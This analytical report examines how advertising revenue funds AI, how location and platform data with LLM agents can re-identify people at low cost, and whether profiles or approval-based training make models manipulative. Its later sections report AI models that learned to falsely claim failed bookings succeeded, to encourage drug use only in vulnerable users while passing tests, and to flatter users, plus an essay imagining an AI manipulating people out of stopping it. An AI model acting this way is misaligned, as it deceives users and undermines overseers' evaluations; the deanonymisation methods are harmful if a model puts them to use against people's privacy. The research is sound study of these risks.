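The gap between the two sorts of chip is also narrowing. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes a Meta chip for training recommenders, with built-in networking hardware. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips* gives its speed as 600 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about three-fifths of an H100's. The chip works in closely linked groups of only 16. Its successor, the MTIA 400, is a general-purpose chip that is five times as fast and works in groups of 72. Meta plans two more chips for 2027 that will mainly run generative AI.

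Chips of that last type could also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Making the attempts is inference. Zuckerberg expected in 2024 that much of what people call training would eventually be models generating data for other models. A company could generate that data on inference chips if they had enough memory to hold a language model. The older ad-serving chips are less likely to have enough.

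Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) went through this change much earlier. The first generation, in 2015, could only run models that were already trained, for services such as search and translation. Later generations could also train models, and Google trained its Gemini models on them. Recent TPUs also have circuits for the table lookups that recommenders depend on, so Google can use the same family of chips for advertising and for Gemini. Meta has had to maintain a more mixed collection of chips, and its engineers complain that this makes it harder to move work between machines and leaves some hardware idle.

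### How advertising pays for AI

Cash is the easiest asset to transfer from advertising to AI. Advertising brought in $114.4 billion of Meta's $117.1 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or 98%, according to Meta's second-quarter results (2026). Its operations generated $64.1 billion in cash, and it spent $50.9 billion on buildings and equipment. At a commonly quoted price of $30,000 each, 129,000 H100s would cost about $3.9 billion, roughly what Meta spent on buildings and equipment every two weeks.

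Even Meta's advertising income did not cover all of this spending in the third quarter of 2026, when capital spending reached $34.9 billion against $32.8 billion of cash from operations (Meta's third-quarter results, 2026). *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts capital spending a year earlier at $19.4 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026, cash from operations still exceeded capital spending by about $11 billion. But Meta had borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, and it is creating a new class of shares, partly to raise money. Investors are presumably more willing to fund Meta because its advertising business is so profitable.

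Alphabet, Google's parent company, is in a similar position. Its third-quarter capital spending was 121% of its cash from operations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports capital spending of $51.4 billion and cash from operations of $42.3 billion. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. A $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine added to the shortfall, but capital spending would have exceeded cash from operations without it.

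These amounts cover more than frontier models. Alphabet earned $82 billion of its $127.6 billion in revenue from advertising and $30.7 billion from its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies. Much of the new equipment presumably serves those customers. Meta's spending covers its feeds and advertising as well as its general AI, and the company says it can shift capacity between them. It also says AI is already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue. If so, part of the spending pays for itself without producing a frontier model.

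### What would have been delayed without advertising?

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without an advertising platform. They raised money from investors and trained their models in other companies' data centres. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft in its early years, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Amazon sell advertising, but they built their cloud businesses by renting computers to customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same year that Meta was struggling to run training jobs on more than 128 GPUs.

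Meta had success with Llama 3 but later fell behind smaller companies, even though it owned some of the largest clusters in the world. By 2025 it had built a cluster that could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks, but it didn't launch what it calls its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, until October 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully independent of advertising money, though. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplied it with chips, and ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) still lists Anthropic among Alphabet's shareholdings. Both developers also drew on research funded by advertising. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Facebook created PyTorch, software that much of the field uses to build and train models. Progress might have been slower for everyone without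 these, but universities and other companies were working on the same problems, so nobody can say by how much.

Meta would have started later. Even well-funded companies struggled to get GPUs in those years, and a new entrant would also have needed buildings with power. A delay of a year or two seems plausible for Meta, and a much shorter one for the frontier as a whole.

The delay could have mattered more for open-weight models. Meta could afford to let anyone download Llama because it earned its money from advertising. Zuckerberg told Patel that outside developers might find cheaper ways to run the models, and that a 10% saving would be worth billions of dollars to Meta. He accepted that some people would try to remove a released model's safeguards. Without Meta's advertising income, people who wanted a capable model they could alter might have had to wait longer. They would probably have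 got one eventually, because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, has since released strong open-weight models without an advertising business.

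## Can advertising and location data be used to identify and target people at scale?

A record of where a phone spends each night is useful to anyone trying to find its owner, even though a model would learn little about biology or hacking from click histories. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial AI models connect personal data gathered for advertising with military intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the work of finding and tracking targets.

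### From advertising data to target lists

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies collect personal data to target advertisements, tune feeds and answer searches, and intelligence services can use the same data.
2. Developers train foundation models on personal data, some of it scraped from public pages and some bought from data brokers.
3. Nobody can reliably stop a trained model from exposing that data. Attackers can extract some of it just by questioning the model, and methods for making a model "unlearn" a record can make the record easier to reconstruct.
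4. Armed forces and their contractors are adapting commercial models for military work, and their adversaries can get the same models.
5. Foundation models therefore link commercial personal data to surveillance systems and automated target lists.

Advertising data has intelligence value, since a broker such as Mobilewalla could use it to work out where people live. It is less clear how much of it ends up in foundation models, because click histories mostly go into recommender models and location records into brokers' databases. Khlaaf and colleagues don't show that anyone has trained a foundation model on bid requests or location histories. Extraction attacks can recover training data, but only what a model happens to have memorised, so an intelligence service that wanted a particular person's movements would do better to buy the location records.

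Some of their own examples involve data that a model receives when someone uses it. The contractor Primer Technologies advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from intelligence gathered from public sources. In another case, somebody connected Meta's smart glasses to a face-search service, which found web pages showing a stranger's face. A language model then used those pages to work out the stranger's name and job. Both systems would work even if the target's details had never been in the model's training data.

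### Data in the model and data supplied to it

If the danger comes from personal data in the training set, anyone who copies the model gets that data too, and developers can reduce the risk by filtering what they train on. But filtering doesn't stop an agency from buying a file from a broker and asking a model to analyse it.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how well models can identify people from memory alone. The researchers chose 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit about their lives and work and had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used those pages to write a fictional interview with each person about using AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. They then asked several models to name each interviewee, with and without web search.

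Three open-weight models named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees even without search, and the best five set-ups with search named 47% to 48%. In about a fifth of interviews, the Chinese model Kimi K3 put the right name into its first search, before seeing any results. Personal information in training data can therefore help identify people, which supports part of Khlaaf and colleagues' case.

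But these were people with a public profile, and the interviews came from pages about them. Wen and Li also tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. A stronger model might have found more, but the gap suggests that memory and search are much less effective at identifying ordinary professionals.

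Finding where someone is depends even more on data supplied at the time. A model that finished training in spring has no record of where a phone was last night, which is often what police or an army need to know. Training data can help identify a person, but their current movements have to come from a broker, a phone company or another live source. The link that Khlaaf and colleagues describe is real, but it mostly arises when an agency gives a model fresh data.

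### What language models change

People could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous data long before language models existed. In 2008, two researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, but they needed a purpose-built algorithm and data that was already in tables. A language model can read a forum post, an employer's web page and a property record, and link them to the same person. It can also infer things that the person never stated. For example, someone who complains about a particular tram line probably lives in the city where it runs.

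Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator. The main change is the price, which was between $1 and $4 per person for their web-searching agents.

Models can also help people build surveillance tools. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with about two-thirds of 110 surveillance-related requests. Hussain also recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China for using ChatGPT to debug software that monitored social media for human rights protests.

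### From a location to a name

A location history can be unique without showing whose it is. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) cites an earlier finding that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users. Naming the people behind such histories was much harder. In 2007 a researcher estimated the home addresses of 172 drivers and looked them up in an online directory, but could name only about 5% of the drivers.

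Thees and colleagues tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 could identify people from phone location data. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. The agents estimated the two addresses, then searched registers, company websites and social media for someone who matched both.

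The agents named 19 people and got 18 right, a precision of 94.7%. The researchers searched by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 people were identifiable. The agents correctly named 18 of those 25, a recall of 72%. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without supervision. At that rate, a million attempts would cost about $2.2 million and take about 12 days if run a thousand at a time, though public directories would probably block that many searches.

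With only 19 names in the sample, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. The agents also had a Swiss register of buildings, which showed whether an address was a family house or a block of flats. People in large blocks were harder to identify because many residents shared one address. The artificial traces imitated the gaps and errors in a real broker's data, but real traces may be noisier. Real traces may also reveal more, such as a weekly visit to a sports club that publishes its members' names.

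It is hard to protect people's privacy by blurring location data before releasing it. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) describes how researchers reversed the anonymisation of a public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan. They then tried several ways of protecting the data and found a steep trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

### From accounts and records to people

Lermen and colleagues tested their agents on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agents to identify each person. For larger searches, they built a method that summarises what each person has written and looks for the closest match in a pool of accounts. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. In another test, they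 took 9,781 Reddit users, split each user's film comments into two artificial accounts, and tried to match the pairs.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used records closer to those that platforms keep. They repeated the Netflix experiment by giving an agent a few slightly altered ratings and asking it to find the matching record among 1,000 users. They also gave an agent 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006.

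| Experiment | Sample | Correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone locations to names (Thees and colleagues) | 43 people | 42% | 95% |
| Forum profiles to names (Lermen and colleagues) | 338 people | 67% | 90% |
| LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts (Lermen and colleagues) | 987 people, 89,000 accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Pairing accounts by film comments (Lermen and colleagues) | 9,781 people | 2.8% | 99% |
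| Two film ratings to a full record, GPT-5 (Ko and colleagues) | pool of 1,000 people | 79% | not reported |
| Search histories to names (Ko and colleagues) | 40 histories | 25% | not reported |
| Interviews to names, best set-ups (Wen and Li) | 822 synthetic interviews | 47–48% | 89–97% for high-confidence answers |

These rates don't apply to the general public. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page are probably less careful about privacy than people with something to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate recall. Ko and colleagues chose AOL histories with recurring references to the same places, jobs or interests, but they excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names, so the agent had to work from less obvious clues. Anyone who identifies the person behind a search history can link that person to every query in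 it, including those about illness, debt or divorce.

In the film experiments, matching was much more successful with more data. On Reddit, recall at 90% precision rose from 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both accounts to 48% for those with ten or more in common. With two Netflix ratings, GPT-5 found 79% of the records, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method. With eight ratings, both found about 99%. A language model therefore adds most when the clues are few or in a form that older software can't read. Platforms hold thousands of recorded actions for many users, so they have long been able to match their own records without a language model.

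Advertisements are a weaker source of clues. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. From the ads alone, a Google model guessed gender correctly for 76% of them and party preference for about 42%. Random guesses weighted by national figures got the party right for only 20%. That comparison may overstate how well the model did, because the volunteers were politically unusual. Always guessing the most common party nationally would have been right for just 3% of them. The model's guesses about income were close to chance. Guesses of this quality might help a campaign decide whom to send a leaflet, but they are not accurate enough to single out a person.

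Models sometimes connect people's records without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small invented tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 matched the person across the tables in 70% to 80% of cases. Instructions to protect privacy reduced this sharply but also made models worse at legitimate work.

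Privacy instructions don't always stop a model from searching for a name. In a test on 143 of their interviews, Wen and Li found that such an instruction cut the average success rate from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

### Government buyers

US agencies, including the FBI, buy location data that they would generally need a warrant to demand from a phone company. In 2022 a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, warned that personal data anyone can buy now covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as material that agencies once had to collect through targeted surveillance.

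In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had bought phone location data without following the department's privacy rules. One was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. Members of Congress have proposed banning such purchases.

Much less is public about whether agencies analyse this data with language models. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was partly about domestic mass surveillance, but it concerned what the contract allowed and doesn't show what the Pentagon was doing.

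ICE is the clearest example of an enforcement agency buying location data. In 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that ICE was buying access to Webloc, a tool from the company Penlink that uses location data from ordinary phones. An officer can select an area on a map, see which phones were there and follow where they went next. If the area is a factory, the phones' overnight locations suggest where its workers live. This requires a good database and simple software, but not a language model.

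ICE has other ways to find immigrants besides advertising data, which probably isn't its main one. In January 2026, 404 Media described ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir made for ICE. It shows possible deportation targets on a map and rates how likely each person is to live at a given address. Its reported sources include addresses held by the federal health department. Hussain notes that ICE has also used face recognition to search driver's licence databases. Purchased location data adds the most to these sources when somebody has moved or doesn't appear in government records.

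### What is known about Lavender

Khlaaf and colleagues point to Lavender, an Israeli military system, as a precedent for AI targeting based on personal data, though they acknowledge it isn't a foundation model. Their main source is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), published by +972 Magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated most of Gaza's population on how likely each person was to be a militant, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

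One officer said that early in the war he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to Abraham's sources, the army had checked a sample and knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't verify either account, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not opened its records. Both accounts describe a computer system that brings together information about suspected militants, but they differ over whether it chose the targets and how carefully people checked them.

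It is also uncertain whether Lavender used platform data. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, that describes how such a system could work. The book gives membership in a WhatsApp group with a known militant as an example of a suspicious sign. That does not establish that Lavender used group membership, or that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, supplied it. WhatsApp has said it doesn't give bulk information to any government. Israel could have learned who was in a group from seized phones or intercepted messages.

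There is no sign in the reporting that Lavender used advertising data either. Israel has its own extensive surveillance of Gaza, so platform tracking probably added little. Lavender is a warning about what an army might do with personal data, but it provides little evidence about where other armies would get theirs.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Following a known person is much easier than searching a whole population for unknown suspects. Suppose a government scans the records of 300 million people for 1,000 terrorists. Its system detects 99% of the terrorists and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

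correct flags = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

false flags = 0.001 × 299,999,000 ≈ 300,000

share of flags that are correct = 990 / (990 + 300,000) ≈ 0.33%

Only about one flag in 300 is correct. There are 300,000 innocent people for every terrorist, and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 300. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about three in a million.

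Governments have tried searches of this kind. Hussain mentions SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that analysed the communication records of 55 million people to estimate who was linked to terrorism. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would have flagged about 55,000 innocent people.

Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method could identify 9% of matchable accounts at 90% precision even when only one account in 10,000 had a match, but their test was too small to establish that precision. They measured false alarms on only about 5,000 accounts that had no match. A single false alarm would have meant a rate of 0.02%, which is already too high for 90% precision when matches are so rare, so the estimate must come from a setting that produced none. Zero false alarms in 5,000 accounts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the identifications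 would be correct.

Language models could make it affordable to review every flagged person a second time. At $2 a file, reading 300,000 files would cost about $600,000. An analyst who spent an hour on each would need about 150 years. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 980 terrorists and 300 innocent people would still be flagged. But two checks of the same records tend to make the same mistakes. A man who lives next door to a bomb-maker will look suspicious both times, because their phones are close together every night.

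The share of correct flags also depends heavily on how many people the government is looking for. With the same error rates, the results would be:

| People sought among 300 million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 300,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 300,000 | 25% |
| 10 million | 9.9 million | 290,000 | 97% |

Mass scanning is a poor way to find terrorists because they are rare, but people who lack a residence permit or support an opposition party may number in the millions. Some groups are also easy to identify from the data. If a phone was in a square for the afternoon while a protest took place there, its owner was very probably at the protest, and no system has to predict who might attend. Rarity is therefore less of an obstacle to a government that wants to punish dissent.

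A repressive government can also tolerate more mistakes. It couldn't easily put 300,000 people on trial, but it could refuse them passports or question them at airports. Wrongful flags may even help it, because people who know that innocent neighbours have been questioned have more reason to avoid the next protest. Officials may not be more careful even when mistakes could kill people. If Abraham's sources are right, the army used Lavender's list even though around 3,700 of the people on it had been marked by mistake.

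The calculation doesn't apply when a government already knows whom it wants to target. To find out where a particular journalist sleeps or whom she meets, it needs only her phone's location history, which a broker may be willing to sell.

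## Do personal profiles and user feedback make AI more manipulative?

Platform data could help AI influence people in two ways. A campaign could give a trained language model a profile of each voter and ask it to tailor its arguments. Or a developer could train a model on what users approve of, click on or buy, and the model may then learn to please people, or to mislead them when that earns more approval. Experiments with real people suggest that a short profile adds little to a model's persuasiveness. Training on approval looks more dangerous, but most of the evidence comes from simulated users.

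### Giving a model a profile

Marketers have long believed that people respond better to messages that suit their personality or values. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT could write such messages. In seven experiments with 1,788 people in total, ChatGPT wrote messages for a psychological type, such as people with a certain personality trait or political ideology. These messages influenced people more than ones that weren't personalised, and ChatGPT could write them from a short instruction naming the trait.

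*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no such benefit in a larger experiment with 8,587 people. To tailor the messages, the researchers inserted demographic and political details about participants into GPT-4's instructions as they took part. The tailored messages shifted opinions by about 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by about 6.2, a difference that chance could easily explain.

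In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied live debates, in which an opponent can respond to the participant as a written message can't. They had 900 people argue for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant, on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the information.

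That result compares a machine that has a profile with a human who doesn't. Isolating the profile's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04), but that figure came from a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) puts the odds 48.7% higher with the profile (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). The comparison had only 150 debates on each side, so the profile might have had no effect or might have doubled the odds.

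The largest experiment is far more precise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also appeared in Science, had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three methods of personalisation:

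- They put the participant's starting score, and the reasons the participant had written down for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with those reasons and nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- They gave the same details to a reward model, a separate model that scored possible replies and picked the one it expected to persuade best.

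On average, personalisation shifted opinion by an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

| Experiment | People | What the model had | Comparison | Effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | A psychological trait or ideology | ChatGPT messages without tailoring | More influence |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Demographic and political details | GPT-4 messages without tailoring | No significant difference |
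| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six survey answers | GPT-4 debating without them | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Starting opinion and reasons, with nine further details in two methods | The same models without them | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports an experiment in which 440 people, and then another 804, rated how persuasive they found ten real political advertisements from Facebook. A language model had scored each advertisement for its appeal to people who are open to new experiences, and the participants took a test of the same trait. The mismatch between person i and advertisement j was

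mismatch = |z(openness of person i) − z(openness of advertisement j)|

where z puts both scores on a common scale. People gave higher ratings to the advertisements that matched them better. But somebody can admire an advertisement without changing their mind. Matz and colleagues also relied largely on people's ratings of messages, whereas the big political experiments measured opinions before and after. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on charity chatbots, where changes to the bot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

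The profiles also differed. Age and party don't reveal much about why someone opposes a new housing estate, and a personality trait might better indicate what tone to use. Teeny and Matz made a similar objection in a letter about the null result. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that testing one model with one way of prompting it could not settle the question, and said their finding might be a lower bound. The 2025 study partly answers the objection, because it gave models the person's own reasons for an opinion. Those reasons ought to be more useful than a personality score in an argument about policy, but they hardly helped.

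A conversation may also make a profile redundant. If a participant tells the model that she can't afford her rent, she has supplied the most useful fact herself, and the model can use it in the next reply without a profile. But this can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring has also failed to help in single messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared generic, tailored and interactive messages on controversial American issues, and found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

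### What makes a model persuasive

In the 2025 study, other changes to the models had a much larger effect than personal data. The table shows how many points each change added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
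| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open-weight Llama models | 2.32 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The comparison for the fourth row is a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them probably came from the training OpenAI did after the model learned from text.

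The average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so a profile increased the effect by about 5%. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. If that relationship is causal, knowing someone's age, party and reasons adds about as much to the shift as one and a half more claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted June 2026) adds evidence that a model can be very persuasive without knowing whom it is talking to. In four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, the AI shifted opinions on British policy by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat. Ordinary participants managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to argue using information,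 and mention no personal profile among the material they gave them.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI to a human pace and shortened its replies, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. They suggest that volume may help because a person who hears more claims is more likely to come across one that convinces them. If so, a model that can make many claims doesn't need a personal profile to predict which one will work.

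This persuasion sometimes included false claims. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false. In the 2025 study, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Lying did not seem to cause the gain in persuasiveness, because telling one model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

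The AI was also better than human canvassers at getting people to give money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21p, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7p. The model's instructions were again about information, in this case what a donation achieves.

Most of the AI's effect on opinion wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Someone who wanted to keep a population persuaded would therefore have to reach people repeatedly, and control of a popular app might be more useful for that than the personal data it holds.

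### Training a model on approval

Training on user feedback changes the model itself, whereas a profile only changes individual messages. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer, and the developer can train the model to give more of the answers that people liked. These ratings are free and reflect what customers want, but training on them rewards the model for anything that gets a thumbs-up, including flattery and false good news.

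Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on a small version of Meta's Llama that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and used the updated version for the next batch.

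In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to return to drugs or violence, and gave good ratings when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these users to go ahead.

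Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice.

A made-up example shows why training can produce this behaviour when so few users are vulnerable. Suppose sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users but only 30% of vulnerable ones, and harmful encouragement gets 20% and 90%:

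| The model's behaviour | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from vulnerable users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the ratings, but a model that can tell the groups apart gets the highest ratings by treating them differently. The overall score rises by only 1.2 points, so a developer who watches the average would see a slightly more popular product. Standard tests may also miss the problem. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored no worse than before on flattery and toxicity.

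The obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, which improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped outright lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

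The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the users would respond. They built in a preference for harmful encouragement, so the result shows the effect of training on such ratings but not how often real people would give them. They argue, plausibly, that a small minority would be enough. On a service with 500 million users, 2% would be 10 million people.

### Competing for an audience

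A company that sells something cares more about winning customers from its rivals than about getting thumbs-ups. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this kind of competition makes models dishonest. They had small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two versions of each and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning versions. In one training method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

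The models usually became more successful and, in nine out of ten comparisons, less honest or otherwise more harmful. The most striking change was in social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6% while the audience preferred the model's posts 7.5 percentage points more often. This was a real deterioration, but from a low base. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 posts in the test.

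Some of the other results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches is about three more pitches in 1,024. The summary also pairs one model's 4.9-point gain in votes with a different model's increases in disinformation and populism. When El and Zou trained Llama to write social media posts, its posts became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Competition therefore doesn't always reward dishonesty. Whether it does may depend on what the audience notices and what the model tries during training.

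El and Zou tested one of their models, a trained Llama model, on real people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions and chose the model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This suggests that what a model learns from a simulated audience can also work on humans. It doesn't show that dishonesty persuaded them, because only 2.6% of that model's pitches contained misrepresentations, up from 2.3% before training.

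Simulated audiences also affect how much platforms add to the danger, because a developer with no users can use a language model to simulate them. A platform's records of what people actually clicked should be more accurate than simulated responses, but nobody has published a comparison.

### Feedback from real people

Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model in their 2025 political study on 56,283 conversations with real people. It learned to predict how far each reply would shift the participant's opinion, and they used it to choose among at least a dozen candidate replies. With the Llama models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It also made the smallest Llama, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The conversations came from paid volunteers, so a well-funded campaign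 could collect similar data without access to a platform.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers to factual and programming questions are right. The model in that study had no information about the people rating it. A model that has a user's history could learn to exploit that user's weaknesses.

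The best-known case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users complained that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. It said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch and released the update anyway.

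The episode shows that approval from real users can help push a widely used model in a harmful direction without anyone intending it. We can't tell how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and never published an experiment that separated their effects. The update flattered users in general, and nobody has shown that it singled out vulnerable people, as the model in the simulation did.

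### Would stored personal data help a deceptive AI?

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, applies these concerns to an AI that pursues goals of its own. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To manipulate someone, an AI needs a good model of how that person thinks.
2. More data about a person makes such a model more accurate.
3. Companies keep personal data for years, and anyone who has it can join separate databases by using an email address or a device code.
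4. An advanced AI could assemble a complete profile by buying data through shell companies or by breaking into data centres.
5. It could then deceive people, or gradually change what they want, until they no longer wished to stop it.

The author accepts that privacy would not protect against an AI that had no need to deceive anyone, and presents privacy as a way to gain time.

The first step of the argument is the weakest. In the 2026 experiments, an AI that had never encountered the participants was more persuasive than world-champion debaters. A reader of the essay also argued that persuasion can work without detailed knowledge of the person, using the essay's own mistake as an example. The essay had originally cited Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns, as proof that targeting works. The author withdrew the example after commenters replied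 that the company's data was too crude to have had much effect. The reader observed that the author had believed a false story about the company even though no one had used a detailed model of the author's mind.

The second step is probably true, but the gain may be small. Giving the model nine details about someone and a written explanation of their views increased persuasion by about 5%. Thousands of recorded actions might increase it more, though many would only repeat what the model could learn by asking.

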